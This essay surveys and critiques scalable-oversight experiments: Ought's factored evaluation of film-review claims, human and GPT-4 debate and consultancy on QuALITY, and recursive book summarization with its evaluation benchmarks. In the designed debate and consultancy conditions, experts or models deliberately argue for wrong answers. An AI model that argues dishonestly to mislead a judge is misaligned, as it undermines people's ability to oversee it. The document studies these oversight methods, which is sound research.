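Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. These are the figures that Ought reported:

| Depth | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
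| 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The rows for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees, although Ought describes the analysis as covering 49 at every depth. Those rows apparently include the two trees that the researchers left out elsewhere. Without them, depth 1 would have 31 to 33 correct verdicts out of 49, compared with 34 at depth 2, so the extra layer added one to three correct verdicts.

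In the depth 0 check, judges answered without the text. They gave both true and false claims a median probability of 50%, and when forced to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. So they couldn't guess the answers from the claims alone, which is a strength of the task.

Depth 1 is the study's closest equivalent to a single-worker baseline. The judge makes the whole decision in one step, with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals. Any evidence for decomposition has to come from the gain between depth 1 and depth 2, and Ought said its results didn't show whether these differ significantly. By the formula in the previous section, telling 0.65 from 0.69 reliably would take about 2,200 claims at each depth, or somewhat fewer if both depths use the same claims. Depth 2 also had a small advantage because judges of the root claim could see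 up to 400 characters of subclaims, some of it template wording.

The scores are probably too high because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to maximize recall while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2 they chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so a single low estimate was enough to reject a tree, even though trees averaged about 32 judgments. At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, accuracy falls to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. At the median with a threshold of 75%, accuracy is 0.55, the same as the tuned accuracy of judges who saw no evidence.

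Judges who each saw only a small part of the argument still found bad steps in some false arguments, but missed them in most. At least one step had a 25th-percentile estimate below 25% in 9 of the 25 trees for false claims, compared with 1 of the 24 trees for true claims. If the researchers had fixed these cut-offs in advance, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

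Judges also disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims. Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough, and suggested that future experimenters might start with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Some people had also judged several steps of the same tree, so they may have known more than the design allowed. Ought tried to avoid this in its scheduling and threw out judgments from people who reported it.

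### Wrong verdicts and doubtful claims

The answer key for the 49 trees depends on one expert's confidence in each label. If the experts are 90% sure of every label and well calibrated, about five labels are wrong. In each case, one Ought employee wrote both the claim and its tree, with instructions to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support well. The employees all knew what the experiment was for.

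The researchers reviewed the errors at the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, where the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. (Ought's summary figures for the same settings imply 8 false claims accepted.) They found 5 of the 12 rejected claims ambiguous and listed no other cause for 2 of those errors. Of the 9 accepted claims, 3 were "not necessarily false". When judges reject a claim that a second careful reader of the whole review might also reject, the score counts it as a failure of decomposition, although the problem is in the question.

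The answer key was therefore in doubt for 8 of the 21 errors. Leaving these trees out would raise accuracy from 28 of 49 (57%) to 28 of 41 (68%), about as much as the researchers gained by tuning the settings. This overstates the correction, because they looked for doubtful claims only among the errors, and some of the correct verdicts may also have matched a doubtful answer by luck. Still, the quality of the claims has a large effect on the score. Ought proposed having several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

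The method failed in a different way when it accepted the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer mocks immature adults as "rich kids angry at their parents" and calls the film "a movie about slumming brats". The full review makes clear that they are adults, for example by mentioning that one is a college graduate, but the rebutting expert could answer only with short quotations, and the facts that show this are hard to fit into one. In some cases of this kind, a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but the limit was 200.

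The error could come from decomposition or from the format of the experiment. Critics of factored cognition expect this kind of failure when evidence is spread over a text and no single worker sees enough of it. But the rules also kept the rebutter from writing "these people are adults" as his own claim and supporting it with several quotations, which a tree is supposed to allow. Ought proposed allowing this but didn't test it, so the cause is still unclear.

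The same rule caused a problem with the claim about the film banned in China. None of its four subclaims establishes that the reviewer was glad to see the political statement spreading, although they look convincing. He was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter couldn't point out the gap because no quotation can show that something is missing, and the judges didn't notice it. They overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 false claims they accepted.

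Other errors do look like real limits of small trees. In one review, the critic makes his approval clear by retelling the humiliations of a decent woman named Ruth, from a racist at the nursing home where she works to a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph is warm, but no single sentence gives much evidence of how good the film is. The evidence was similarly indirect or ambiguous for half of the 12 rejected claims. Ought expected larger trees to help because they leave room to discuss such nuances.

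### What a short text can prove

The reviews ran to about 5,000 characters, which one person can read in about four minutes. At depth 2, Ought used about 32 judgments per review, plus the work of two experts, to settle a question that a single reader could have answered in a few minutes. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that bounded workers together can solve problems that no individual can.

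The experiment divides only the judging. The experts each read the entire review, understand it and decide what to quote. A good result would show that people can check someone else's understanding in pieces, which is useful if capable experts or models already exist, but it would tell you little about whether understanding itself can be built from small pieces of work.

Ought answered the objection that its texts were too short by arguing that the experiments had to share a knowledge gap with real situations, in which the person asking knows less than the experts. Hiding a short text is an easy way to create this gap, and Ought always meant to widen it. The 2020 study listed the next goals: using trees of depth 5 to reliably judge more kinds of claims than trees of depth 2 can, judging claims about whole collections of books, and eventually having laypeople, in fields unfamiliar to them,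 spot-check complex arguments by experts.

This is a fair defence of where Ought started. It would be stronger if the results had improved with depth, because the plan depends on larger trees doing better than small ones, and the 2020 study couldn't show that. The gap between the judge and the experts also changes in kind as it grows. A judge who hasn't read a film review could understand all of it, and could close the gap by reading for four minutes. With a physics question, the judge may not understand the quotations, and much of the evidence is not in any one text that both experts can quote from. Success with hidden reviews would therefore be stronger evidence about longer hidden texts than about unfamiliar subjects.

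Failure on short texts would be stronger evidence against the method than failure on long ones, because the method should work best on short texts. But this holds only if the experimenter knows that the method caused the failure, and with the reviews Ought often couldn't tell.

### Why the experiments stopped

Owain Evans (2020) presented the study on the forum LessWrong, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, as a way to learn about the prospects of debate and Iterated Distillation and Amplification. Another member, Wei Dai, later asked whether this had been the last update, since the experiments didn't seem conclusive to him and the promised follow-ups hadn't appeared. He also asked what this implied for factored cognition, but nobody replied to him there.

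Ought gave something like an answer in August 2022, when its staff took questions on another forum. Someone asked why they were building Elicit, an AI research assistant that helps people find and read scientific papers, instead of working directly on alignment. Ought replied that in the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. They could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in real use. With a product, the users determine which tasks matter.

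This explanation doesn't settle Wei Dai's question. On a charitable reading, the experiments were uninformative, and factored cognition is as plausible as it was before them. A sceptic could reply that if a method works only on carefully chosen tasks, that is itself a finding. Ought's remarks are consistent with both readings. Ought acknowledged that building a product doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the best way to fix a problem for users may be to use a larger model, from which the team would learn nothing about decomposition, and a team that believes in decomposition may use it where it isn't needed.

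Ought kept the idea of factored cognition after it stopped the experiments. Ought's *The spectrum* (April 2022) is about process-based systems, which are AI systems that people supervise by checking the steps of the work instead of the results. It describes the fundamental problem in building such systems as breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, and equates this problem with factored cognition.

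Stuhlmüller has since raised the same doubt about other people's experiments. Commenting as stuhlmueller, he asked how much the negative results on one- and two-turn debates are due to giving the judge so little text, and how much to incidental choices about how people can interact with the models.

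## QuALITY, a set of questions on long stories that skimmers get wrong

Ought's film reviews took about four minutes to read, and each answer depended on one expert's reading. The passages in QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions from New York University, are several times longer, and several people who have read the whole passage have to agree on each answer. Other people have tried to answer every question by skimming. Their results give a rough single-worker baseline, and the full readers' results give a rough full-information ceiling. QuALITY has become a standard test for debate, and Bowman and colleagues used it in their sandwiching experiment.

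### Writers, readers and skimmers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) uses 381 texts. Of these, 285 are stories, mostly science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The average text has 5,159 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or a little under 4,000 words, and takes perhaps 18 minutes to read.

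The team hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole passage and wrote ten four-option questions about it. (The writers of NarrativeQA, an earlier set about books and films, worked from summaries.) Writers earned a bonus for every question that careful readers could answer and skimmers couldn't.

Two groups then tested the questions. In the untimed group, three people per question, or five for the questions reserved for testing models, read the passage and answered at their own pace. They also rated whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was most tempting. The correct answer is the one chosen by a majority of these readers and the question's writer, with one vote each. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority or that most readers found ambiguous,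 which left 6,737 of 7,620.

The second group did speed validation. Five people read each question and its options, then pressed a button to reveal the passage. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, and another 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared. If most of the five were wrong, the question went into the hard subset, which has 3,360 questions. The whole process cost $9.10 for each question kept in the dataset, or about $61,000 in total.

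To measure the ceiling on accuracy, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions. The majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of all questions, 97.0% of easy ones and 89.1% of hard ones. A single reader would probably score a little lower. The gap between easy and hard questions suggests that some questions are in the hard subset because their official answers are doubtful, since skimmers would tend to miss those too.

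### How much of the story a hard question needs

Skimmers can get a question wrong because its answer is spread over the whole story or because the answer is in one paragraph that they didn't find in time. Only the first kind of question requires workers to combine information from different places, while the second can be answered if one worker finds the paragraph.

The untimed readers' ratings suggest that the second kind is more common. Only 26.1% of their ratings of hard questions said the question needed at least a third of the passage, compared with 21.7% for easy questions. Another 55.2% said a hard question needed a long paragraph or two, and 18.7% said it needed a sentence or two. Readers barely agreed on these ratings, though, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the rating of any single question means little.

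Pang and colleagues also found that choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage scored 26.6%, about the same as guessing. But the best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%, so the wording of the options gives some clues to the answers. This score is uncomfortably close to the 48.2% that skimmers got with the passage.

With 300 words of the passage, chosen to match the question, the same model reached 55.4%. When the excerpt was chosen to match the correct answer instead, which is cheating but gives an upper limit for search, the best score was 78.3%. Pang and colleagues concluded that excerpts aren't enough and that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. But models from 2021 were also poor readers, which may explain the missing points. Testing the same model on the full text would settle this, but most of the models in the study couldn't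 take in a whole passage.

### Five skimmers are a small sample

Five people decided whether each question was hard. A question that 60% of all skimmers would answer correctly still gets the label if, by bad luck, at most two of these five are right. The chance of that is the sum of the chances that none, one or two of them are right:

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

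So almost a third of such questions end up in the hard subset, although most new skimmers would get them right. The same formula gives the chance for other questions:

| Skimmers who would answer correctly | Chance of the hard label |
|---|---|
| 20% | 94% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 80% | 6% |

How much this matters depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, which the published figures don't show. If every skimmer had a 48.2% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would put 53% of the questions in the hard subset, close to the actual half. The original five skimmers would have scored 31% on these questions, but new skimmers would score 48%.

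If the questions were instead spread evenly, from those that no skimmer can answer to those that every skimmer can, half of them would again get the label, but the original skimmers would have scored 20% on these and new ones would score 29%. The truth is probably nearer to this second case. Careful readers and models also did worse on the hard questions, so the label reflects a real difference.

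In the first case, an experimenter who used the original skimmers' 31% as the baseline would credit a tree that scored 48% with a 17-point gain, even though one new person would have done just as well. The baseline for hard questions therefore has to come from workers who had no part in the labelling.

The hard label also depends on how much practice the skimmers had. They came from a pool of 45 people, and their average score rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. A question that the average skimmer answers correctly 39.5% of the time has a 69% chance of being labeled hard, but at 58.4% the chance is 35%. The same question could therefore have been labeled hard in the first round and easy in the last. New workers without this practice might do worse than the original ones.

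In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave new crowd workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage and two options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. For many questions, the team used that wrong option because at least three of the five original skimmers had chosen it, so the original skimmers can't have scored more than 40% on these questions. The new workers scored about 70%.

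Part of this jump comes from giving workers two options instead of four and twice as much time. But the new workers did worse, at 62.5%, on questions where only the untimed readers had singled out the wrong option. The team had expected the opposite and found no compelling explanation. Chance in the labelling would explain why the questions that fooled skimmers were no harder for the new workers, but not why they were easier.

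### Judges who can't read the story

Since 2022, researchers have mainly used QuALITY to test whether a judge who hasn't read a story can get the right answer from people or models who have read it. The judge usually chooses between the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Parrish and colleagues first had fourteen professional writers each read a story and argue for one of the options in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The judges were the workers who had 90 seconds with the passage. With the passage alone, they scored 62.5% to 70.2%, depending on how the team had chosen the wrong option. With the quotations added, they scored 72.3% to 74.0%, but with the arguments added as well, they scored only 67.7% to 71.7%.

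The problem might have been that the writers hadn't responded to each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), other writers added counter-arguments. Sixteen selected judges had five minutes per decision and could decline to answer. Their decisions were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant.

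Later experiments hid the story from the judge completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers, in turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost points for each extra round. The experiment compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The judge didn't know when, so always believing the expert would give 50% accuracy.

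Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human experts with language models. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. The judges were either 21 people or other models. These are the main results of the two studies, in per cent of correct verdicts:

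| Study and judges | No help | One consultant | Two debaters | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging people | not measured | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | not measured | 80 | 78 | about 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

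For the model judges, debate closed (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the headroom. The share for human judges is much less certain, because Khan and colleagues didn't give them the text and relied on the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had found for hard questions. Debate closed almost all of the headroom if the ceiling is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%. The true ceiling must be above 89%, because the combined verdicts of several judges on the same debate question were right up to 98% of the time.

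The human baseline of 60% is also shaky, because it comes from 24 questions that were not among the 47 in the main test. It is 10 points above chance, so either people can sometimes pick the correct option because it sounds more plausible, as the question-only models seem to do, or this small batch was unusually easy to guess.

Michael and colleagues based their ceiling on debaters' judgments of the official answers. They used only questions on which all the untimed readers, three to five per question, had agreed. After each debate, they asked the debaters, who had spent far longer on the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters considered 10% of the answers arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong, so about one question in eight was in doubt despite the readers' unanimous agreement. QuALITY's answers are much better supported than those in Ought's film review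 study, but a perfect score would be suspicious.

### Quotations or divided work?

In all of these experiments, each expert knows the entire story and a single judge reads the entire exchange, so the reading is not split across a tree. A gain could come from the judge checking claims one at a time, as factored evaluation would require, or simply from experts finding the right lines and passing them to the judge.

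Most of the evidence suggests that quotations help judges more than arguments do. Parrish and colleagues found that only the quotations helped. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when the debaters could only quote, less accurately when they could quote and argue, and least accurately when they could only argue, because arguing in their own words gave the debater defending the wrong answer more room to lie. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The most common cause of human judges' mistakes, in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong lines.

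In the human debates, the experts revealed on average 3.5% of the story to the judge, or fewer than 1,000 characters. That is roughly 170 words, not much more than a person can read in the 40 seconds of speed validation. A judge therefore sees about as much of the story as a skimmer does, but someone who knows the story chose the passages the judge sees.

It also matters who chooses the evidence. Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, 5.8% on average, but their judges were right less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent will quote the line that a debater leaves out. So debate seems to do better than consultancy because the evidence is chosen more fairly, not because there is more of it or because the labour is better divided.

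Quotations also have limits that Ought had already run into. One question in Parrish and colleagues' second study asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. Khan and colleagues attributed 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates partly to answers that are hard to demonstrate with quotations.

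In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with equally strong or weaker models as judges. In three of the tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Across these three, judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered without the article, but no better than judges who had it. On the other tasks, where debaters and judges saw the same material, debate gave little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier trials, in which arguments from GPT-4 didn't help a weaker model with exam questions.

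If debate worked by making hard reasoning easier to check, it should also have helped on at least some of the tasks without hidden material. It mostly didn't, which suggests that the judge's main problem in the QuALITY experiments was missing information. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training prepares models to answer questions directly and not to judge debates. That could also explain the result, because it would put debate at a disadvantage wherever a model can answer by itself.

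Researchers still hide the stories from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) keeps the design in which two debaters have the text and the judge sees only the transcript. Each debater argues both sides, because some answers are easier to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats these experiments as cases where the judge lacks decisive evidence. It instead uses subjects with verifiable answers, to test whether a critic helps the judge check an answer.

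The experiments support the claim that a judge who reads less than a thousand words about a story can usually settle a dispute over it, if capable experts choose those words and a tool verifies the quotations. They don't test whether workers who have each read only part of the story could find the same evidence. To test that, an experimenter would have to limit the reading of both the experts and the judge.

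### A limit for models that can read everything

In 2021, the technology limited scores, because the best of Pang and colleagues' models couldn't read a whole story and had to work from excerpts. By late 2023, GPT-4-Turbo could read the full text, and it scored 92.5% when each question had two answer options. If it answered some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, it answered 85% reliably and would have scored about 89% with four options, the same score human readers got on the hard questions. The models of 2026 are much stronger and can read far longer texts, so a single model given the whole story probably has little room to improve except on questions whose official answers are doubtful.

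As with MuSiQue, the experimenter now has to impose a limit. The 45-second limit still works for people. At 220 words a minute, a person reads about 150 words while the passage is visible, so it takes around 26 people to read an average story once. Together they spend as much time reading as one person would spend on the whole story, and asking and answering subquestions takes additional time.

With models, the simplest way to limit what each worker sees is to cut the story into pieces. An average story makes eleven pieces of 500 tokens, and each goes to a separate worker who doesn't see the others. If each worker sends up to 50 words to the worker at the root, the root reads at most 550 words, fewer than the judges read in Khan and colleagues' debates. No worker knows the whole story, a condition the debate experiments don't test.

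The baseline for such a tree should be one worker with the piece that best matches the question, because in about three quarters of their ratings of hard questions, readers thought that at most a long paragraph or two was enough. A tree is more useful when the answer depends on at least a third of the story, which means at least four pieces. The experimenter can use the readers' ratings, which are included in the set, to look for such questions. Michael and colleagues similarly left out questions that needed only a sentence or two. Because readers disagree so much, collecting more ratings first would be safer.

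The question-only check also needs repeating with every new model. Michael and colleagues warned that the stories are probably in GPT-4's training data, because Project Gutenberg is public. In Khan and colleagues' test, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the text, so it evidently couldn't use any memory of the stories, but a later model might. The answers to the training and development questions are public too, as Pang and colleagues withheld only the answers to the 2,128 test questions.

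Even with all this in place, the limit is artificial, a word Kenton and colleagues also use for judges who see only quotations. QuALITY is therefore a reasonable test of whether a tree can pass information upwards without losing it, but a poor way to show that anyone needs the tree, since a model can read the entire story in one cheap call.

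## Summaries of whole books and questions about them

Experiments with QuALITY now need an artificial reading limit, but in 2021 whole books were too long for a model to read at once. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while the novels OpenAI wanted it to summarize averaged over 100,000 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) got GPT-3 to summarize the novels by splitting up the work. Paul Christiano was on the team, and the method is a simplified form of his Iterated Distillation and Amplification.

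### A tree of summaries

A short program cuts the book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens each, preferably at paragraph or chapter breaks. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins the summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring passages, and the model summarizes those in at most 192 tokens. This repeats with groups of up to eight summaries until one summary of at most 384 tokens covers the whole book. Most books need three layers of summaries of summaries, and the model reads the original text only when it writes the first summaries.

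Passages late in a book make little sense alone, so each node also gets as many earlier summaries from its own layer as will fit. A worker summarizing pages 5 and 6 would also read the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The nodes therefore aren't fully independent, and a mistake about who someone is can spread to later summaries in the same layer as well as to the layers above.

Nobody has to think of subquestions, because every node does the same job. This avoids the problem that Ought's participants struggled with for months, but it also means the experiment doesn't test whether people or models can split a problem well.

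### Why the team trained on single nodes

The model learned from people who hadn't read the books. They first wrote summaries for single nodes, which the model learned to imitate. They then picked the better of two summaries the model had written of the same input. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the team used its predictions as the reward for training the first.

The alternative was to pay people to read whole books. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took another hour or more. A summary for one node generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including the reading, so each whole-book example would have taken over 50 times as long. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, the team would have got summaries of at most 2,000 books. One reader could write several summaries of the same book, but Wu and colleagues found it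 hard to get people to write ones that differed.

One version of the model was trained on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the node that combines them, a small part of the tree. It did about as well on whole books as a version trained on all layers of the tree.

The experiment lacks the usual single-worker baseline, and it has no comparison with a model that read whole books, because no model could. It shows that people can train a model on small pieces of a long task, but not how much the tree of subtasks improves or worsens the results compared with reading the book undivided.

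### How to tell whether a summary is good

A book has no single correct summary. Wu and colleagues used four substitutes for a correct answer, and each misses different mistakes.

The check that takes the least work is a rating at a single node. The rater sees what the model saw and can notice a wrong name or a missing event. But raters were told to judge each summary only against its direct input, so they couldn't notice mistakes already in that input. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". A rater one layer up would read only that he proposed marriage, and might well mark down a summary that left the proposal out.

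People who have read the book can catch this kind of mistake. The team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model wrote three summaries per book. Over 5% of them (only about six summaries) got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes got. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also got lower ratings than the model's work on any of the separate tasks, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate when summaries of parts are combined into a summary of the whole book.

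Ratings by readers are the most trustworthy of the four, but 80 readings at 12 hours each take 960 hours. Language models can't necessarily replace these readers. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect made-up content in summaries of novels. It reports that InternLM2.5-20B, an open model, scored 0.545 on texts of 16,000 tokens and 0.480 on texts of 100,000 tokens, where guessing gives 0.5.

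A summary can be scored against a reference summary without a human reader. BookSum is a set of books with summaries that people had already written. Rouge-L, one of the scores used with it, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Wu and colleagues' best models scored about 17, compared with 13.8 for the best earlier model. A program that looked at the reference and picked the sentences from the book that matched it best scored 18.3. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, their tree method scored 0.18 and this program 0.08, so the two scores rank them differently. Such scores also change very little for some serious mistakes, such as writing "She refuses his offer of marriage" instead of "She accepts his offer of marriage", where only one word differs.

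BookSum's books may also have been in GPT-3's training data. When the team tried a Harry Potter text with many characters renamed, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the team had given Voldemort a different name.

The fourth substitute is to ask questions about the book and check whether the summary contains the answers. The result depends on which facts the questions cover.

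### Questions written from summaries

*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) presents 46,765 questions about 1,567 books and film scripts averaging about 60,000 tokens each. The question writers read only a Wikipedia summary of each story and imagined they were testing students who had read the full text. This kept the cost down and made it unlikely that a question would copy a single sentence of the story.

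Every question in NarrativeQA is about something a summary had kept. *ReadTwice* (2021) reports that models given the Wikipedia summary scored 57 to 60 on Rouge-L, while its own system, working from the full text, scored 23. A tree whose final summary resembled the Wikipedia summary could therefore do very well on NarrativeQA while losing everything else in the book.

The questions are also mostly simple. More than 60% begin with "what" or "who" and fewer than 10% with "why", as Pang and colleagues pointed out when they explained why they built QuALITY. The answers average 4.7 tokens. One question asks in what year a man named Rogers wakes from a long sleep. The answer is 2419, and the book is called *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*

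The texts are often famous, and models have seen many discussions of them in training. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 the questions without any summary, it beat the best published results on every measure except Rouge-L, where it nearly matched them. The questions therefore fail the question-only check. Kočiský and colleagues had tried to keep models from answering without the text by replacing characters' names with codes. With the codes, a model that saw only the questions scored 13 on Rouge-L, and another that also got the 20 best-matching excerpts scored 14, so the excerpts barely helped the 2017 models.

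Free-text answers are also hard to score. Kočiský and colleagues scored one person's answers against another's and got a Rouge-L of only 57, although both people had read the same summary. A program that looked up the official answer and copied the closest words from the summary scored 60, so the human score isn't a real ceiling. A newer approach is to have a language model judge whether an answer is right. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) reports both kinds of score for a model that read only the page sharing the most keywords with the question, less than 3% of an average book. The model scored 16.5 on Rouge-L, but 43.5% of its answers were acceptable by the stricter of two model ratings, perhaps partly because it had memorized some of the books.

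Some NarrativeQA questions don't match the supplied text. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tasks, corrected questions whose main character doesn't appear in the text. Wu and colleagues found that a substantial percentage of the questions seemed to be about a different book.

### Claims about novels that models haven't read

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, avoided most of these problems by recruiting people who had already read a recent novel. These 23 readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024. The set is called NoCha, and its books average 98,500 words. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event. In the sample pair on NoCha's website, a character called Nusis tries to work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and she succeeds only in the false claim.

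The whole project cost about $3.30 per pair, much less than the $9.10 per question for QuALITY, because it didn't have to pay anyone to read the books, which are about 25 times as long as QuALITY's texts.

A model is given the book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both the true and the false claim correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that calls everything false gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs. GPT-4o did best in the first tests, with about 77% of single claims right but only 55.8% of pairs. All the open models scored below 25% on pairs, partly because several of them gave one label more often than the other.

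Other readers of the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97.4%. If those claims were 76 complete pairs and the four disagreements fell in different pairs, the readers would have got 72 pairs right, which would put the ceiling on pairs at about 95%, well above the accuracy of any model of that time.

Readers also judged how much of the book was needed to check each of 121 pairs. They said 12% needed one or two sentences, 40% a longer passage, and 48% the whole book. The commercial models got 59.8% of the first group right, 47.6% of the second, and 41.6% of the third.

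NoCha also did well on the check with matching fragments. With only the five excerpts that best matched a claim, about 1,400 words, GPT-4o scored 28.2%. On pairs that require the whole book, it scored 25.9%, which is no better than guessing. It mostly answered "false", probably because it hadn't found support for the claim. With 50 excerpts, about a sixth of the average book, it scored 49.7%, not far below its score with the full text.

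There is some evidence that splitting up the reading could help. Four of the books are short story collections, and some models did much worse when given the whole collection than when given only the relevant story. Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points. But the experimenters had picked the relevant story, which a tree would have to do by itself.

The scoring rule reduces lucky guesses but doesn't eliminate them. Three members of the team checked the models' explanations for correctly judged claims and found that 17% to 66% of the explanations were wrong, depending on the model. The protection against memory also weakens over time, because a model trained in 2026 may have seen novels from 2023 or their reviews. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the claims private and have promised to add new books.

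### Newer tests with whole novels

*NovelHopQA* (2025) builds questions with known answers from 83 out-of-copyright novels. It starts with a question about one paragraph, then adds up to three more paragraphs, rewriting the question each time. The results resemble MuSiQue's chained questions and have a similar weakness for testing trees, because a worker who finds the four or fewer relevant paragraphs needs nothing else from the book. Since the books are old, a worker may also answer from memory.

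*SagaScale* (2026) measures that risk by asking each model the questions without the book before testing it with retrieved excerpts and with the full text. Each model answers only questions about books that fit into its context window, so scores for different models can't be compared.

Fiction.liveBench separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions. It has 36 questions about 30 stories. Each story comes in several lengths that all preserve the key details, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. If a model answers a question correctly from the short version but wrongly from the long one, the question itself isn't too hard for it. For a tree, the short version shows how well the model could answer from a perfect summary.

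*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) asks for a plot summary, a description of the story's world, and the amount of time that passes in the story. None of the seven models it tested stayed reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of the average NoCha novel. Newer models may manage more. A tree could plausibly answer the question about time by having each node report how much time passes in its passage and each parent add these up, although flashbacks would make the total wrong.

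### What the layers lose

A book of 200 passages with 600 tokens each has 120,000 tokens. At full length, the first summaries in Wu and colleagues' tree keep 25,600 tokens, the next layer about 3,800, and the final summary 384, or roughly one token in 300. A fact reaches the final summary only if every layer keeps it. If each of four layers has a 95% chance of keeping it, it reaches the final summary 81% of the time (0.95⁴). At 50% per layer, that falls to 6%.

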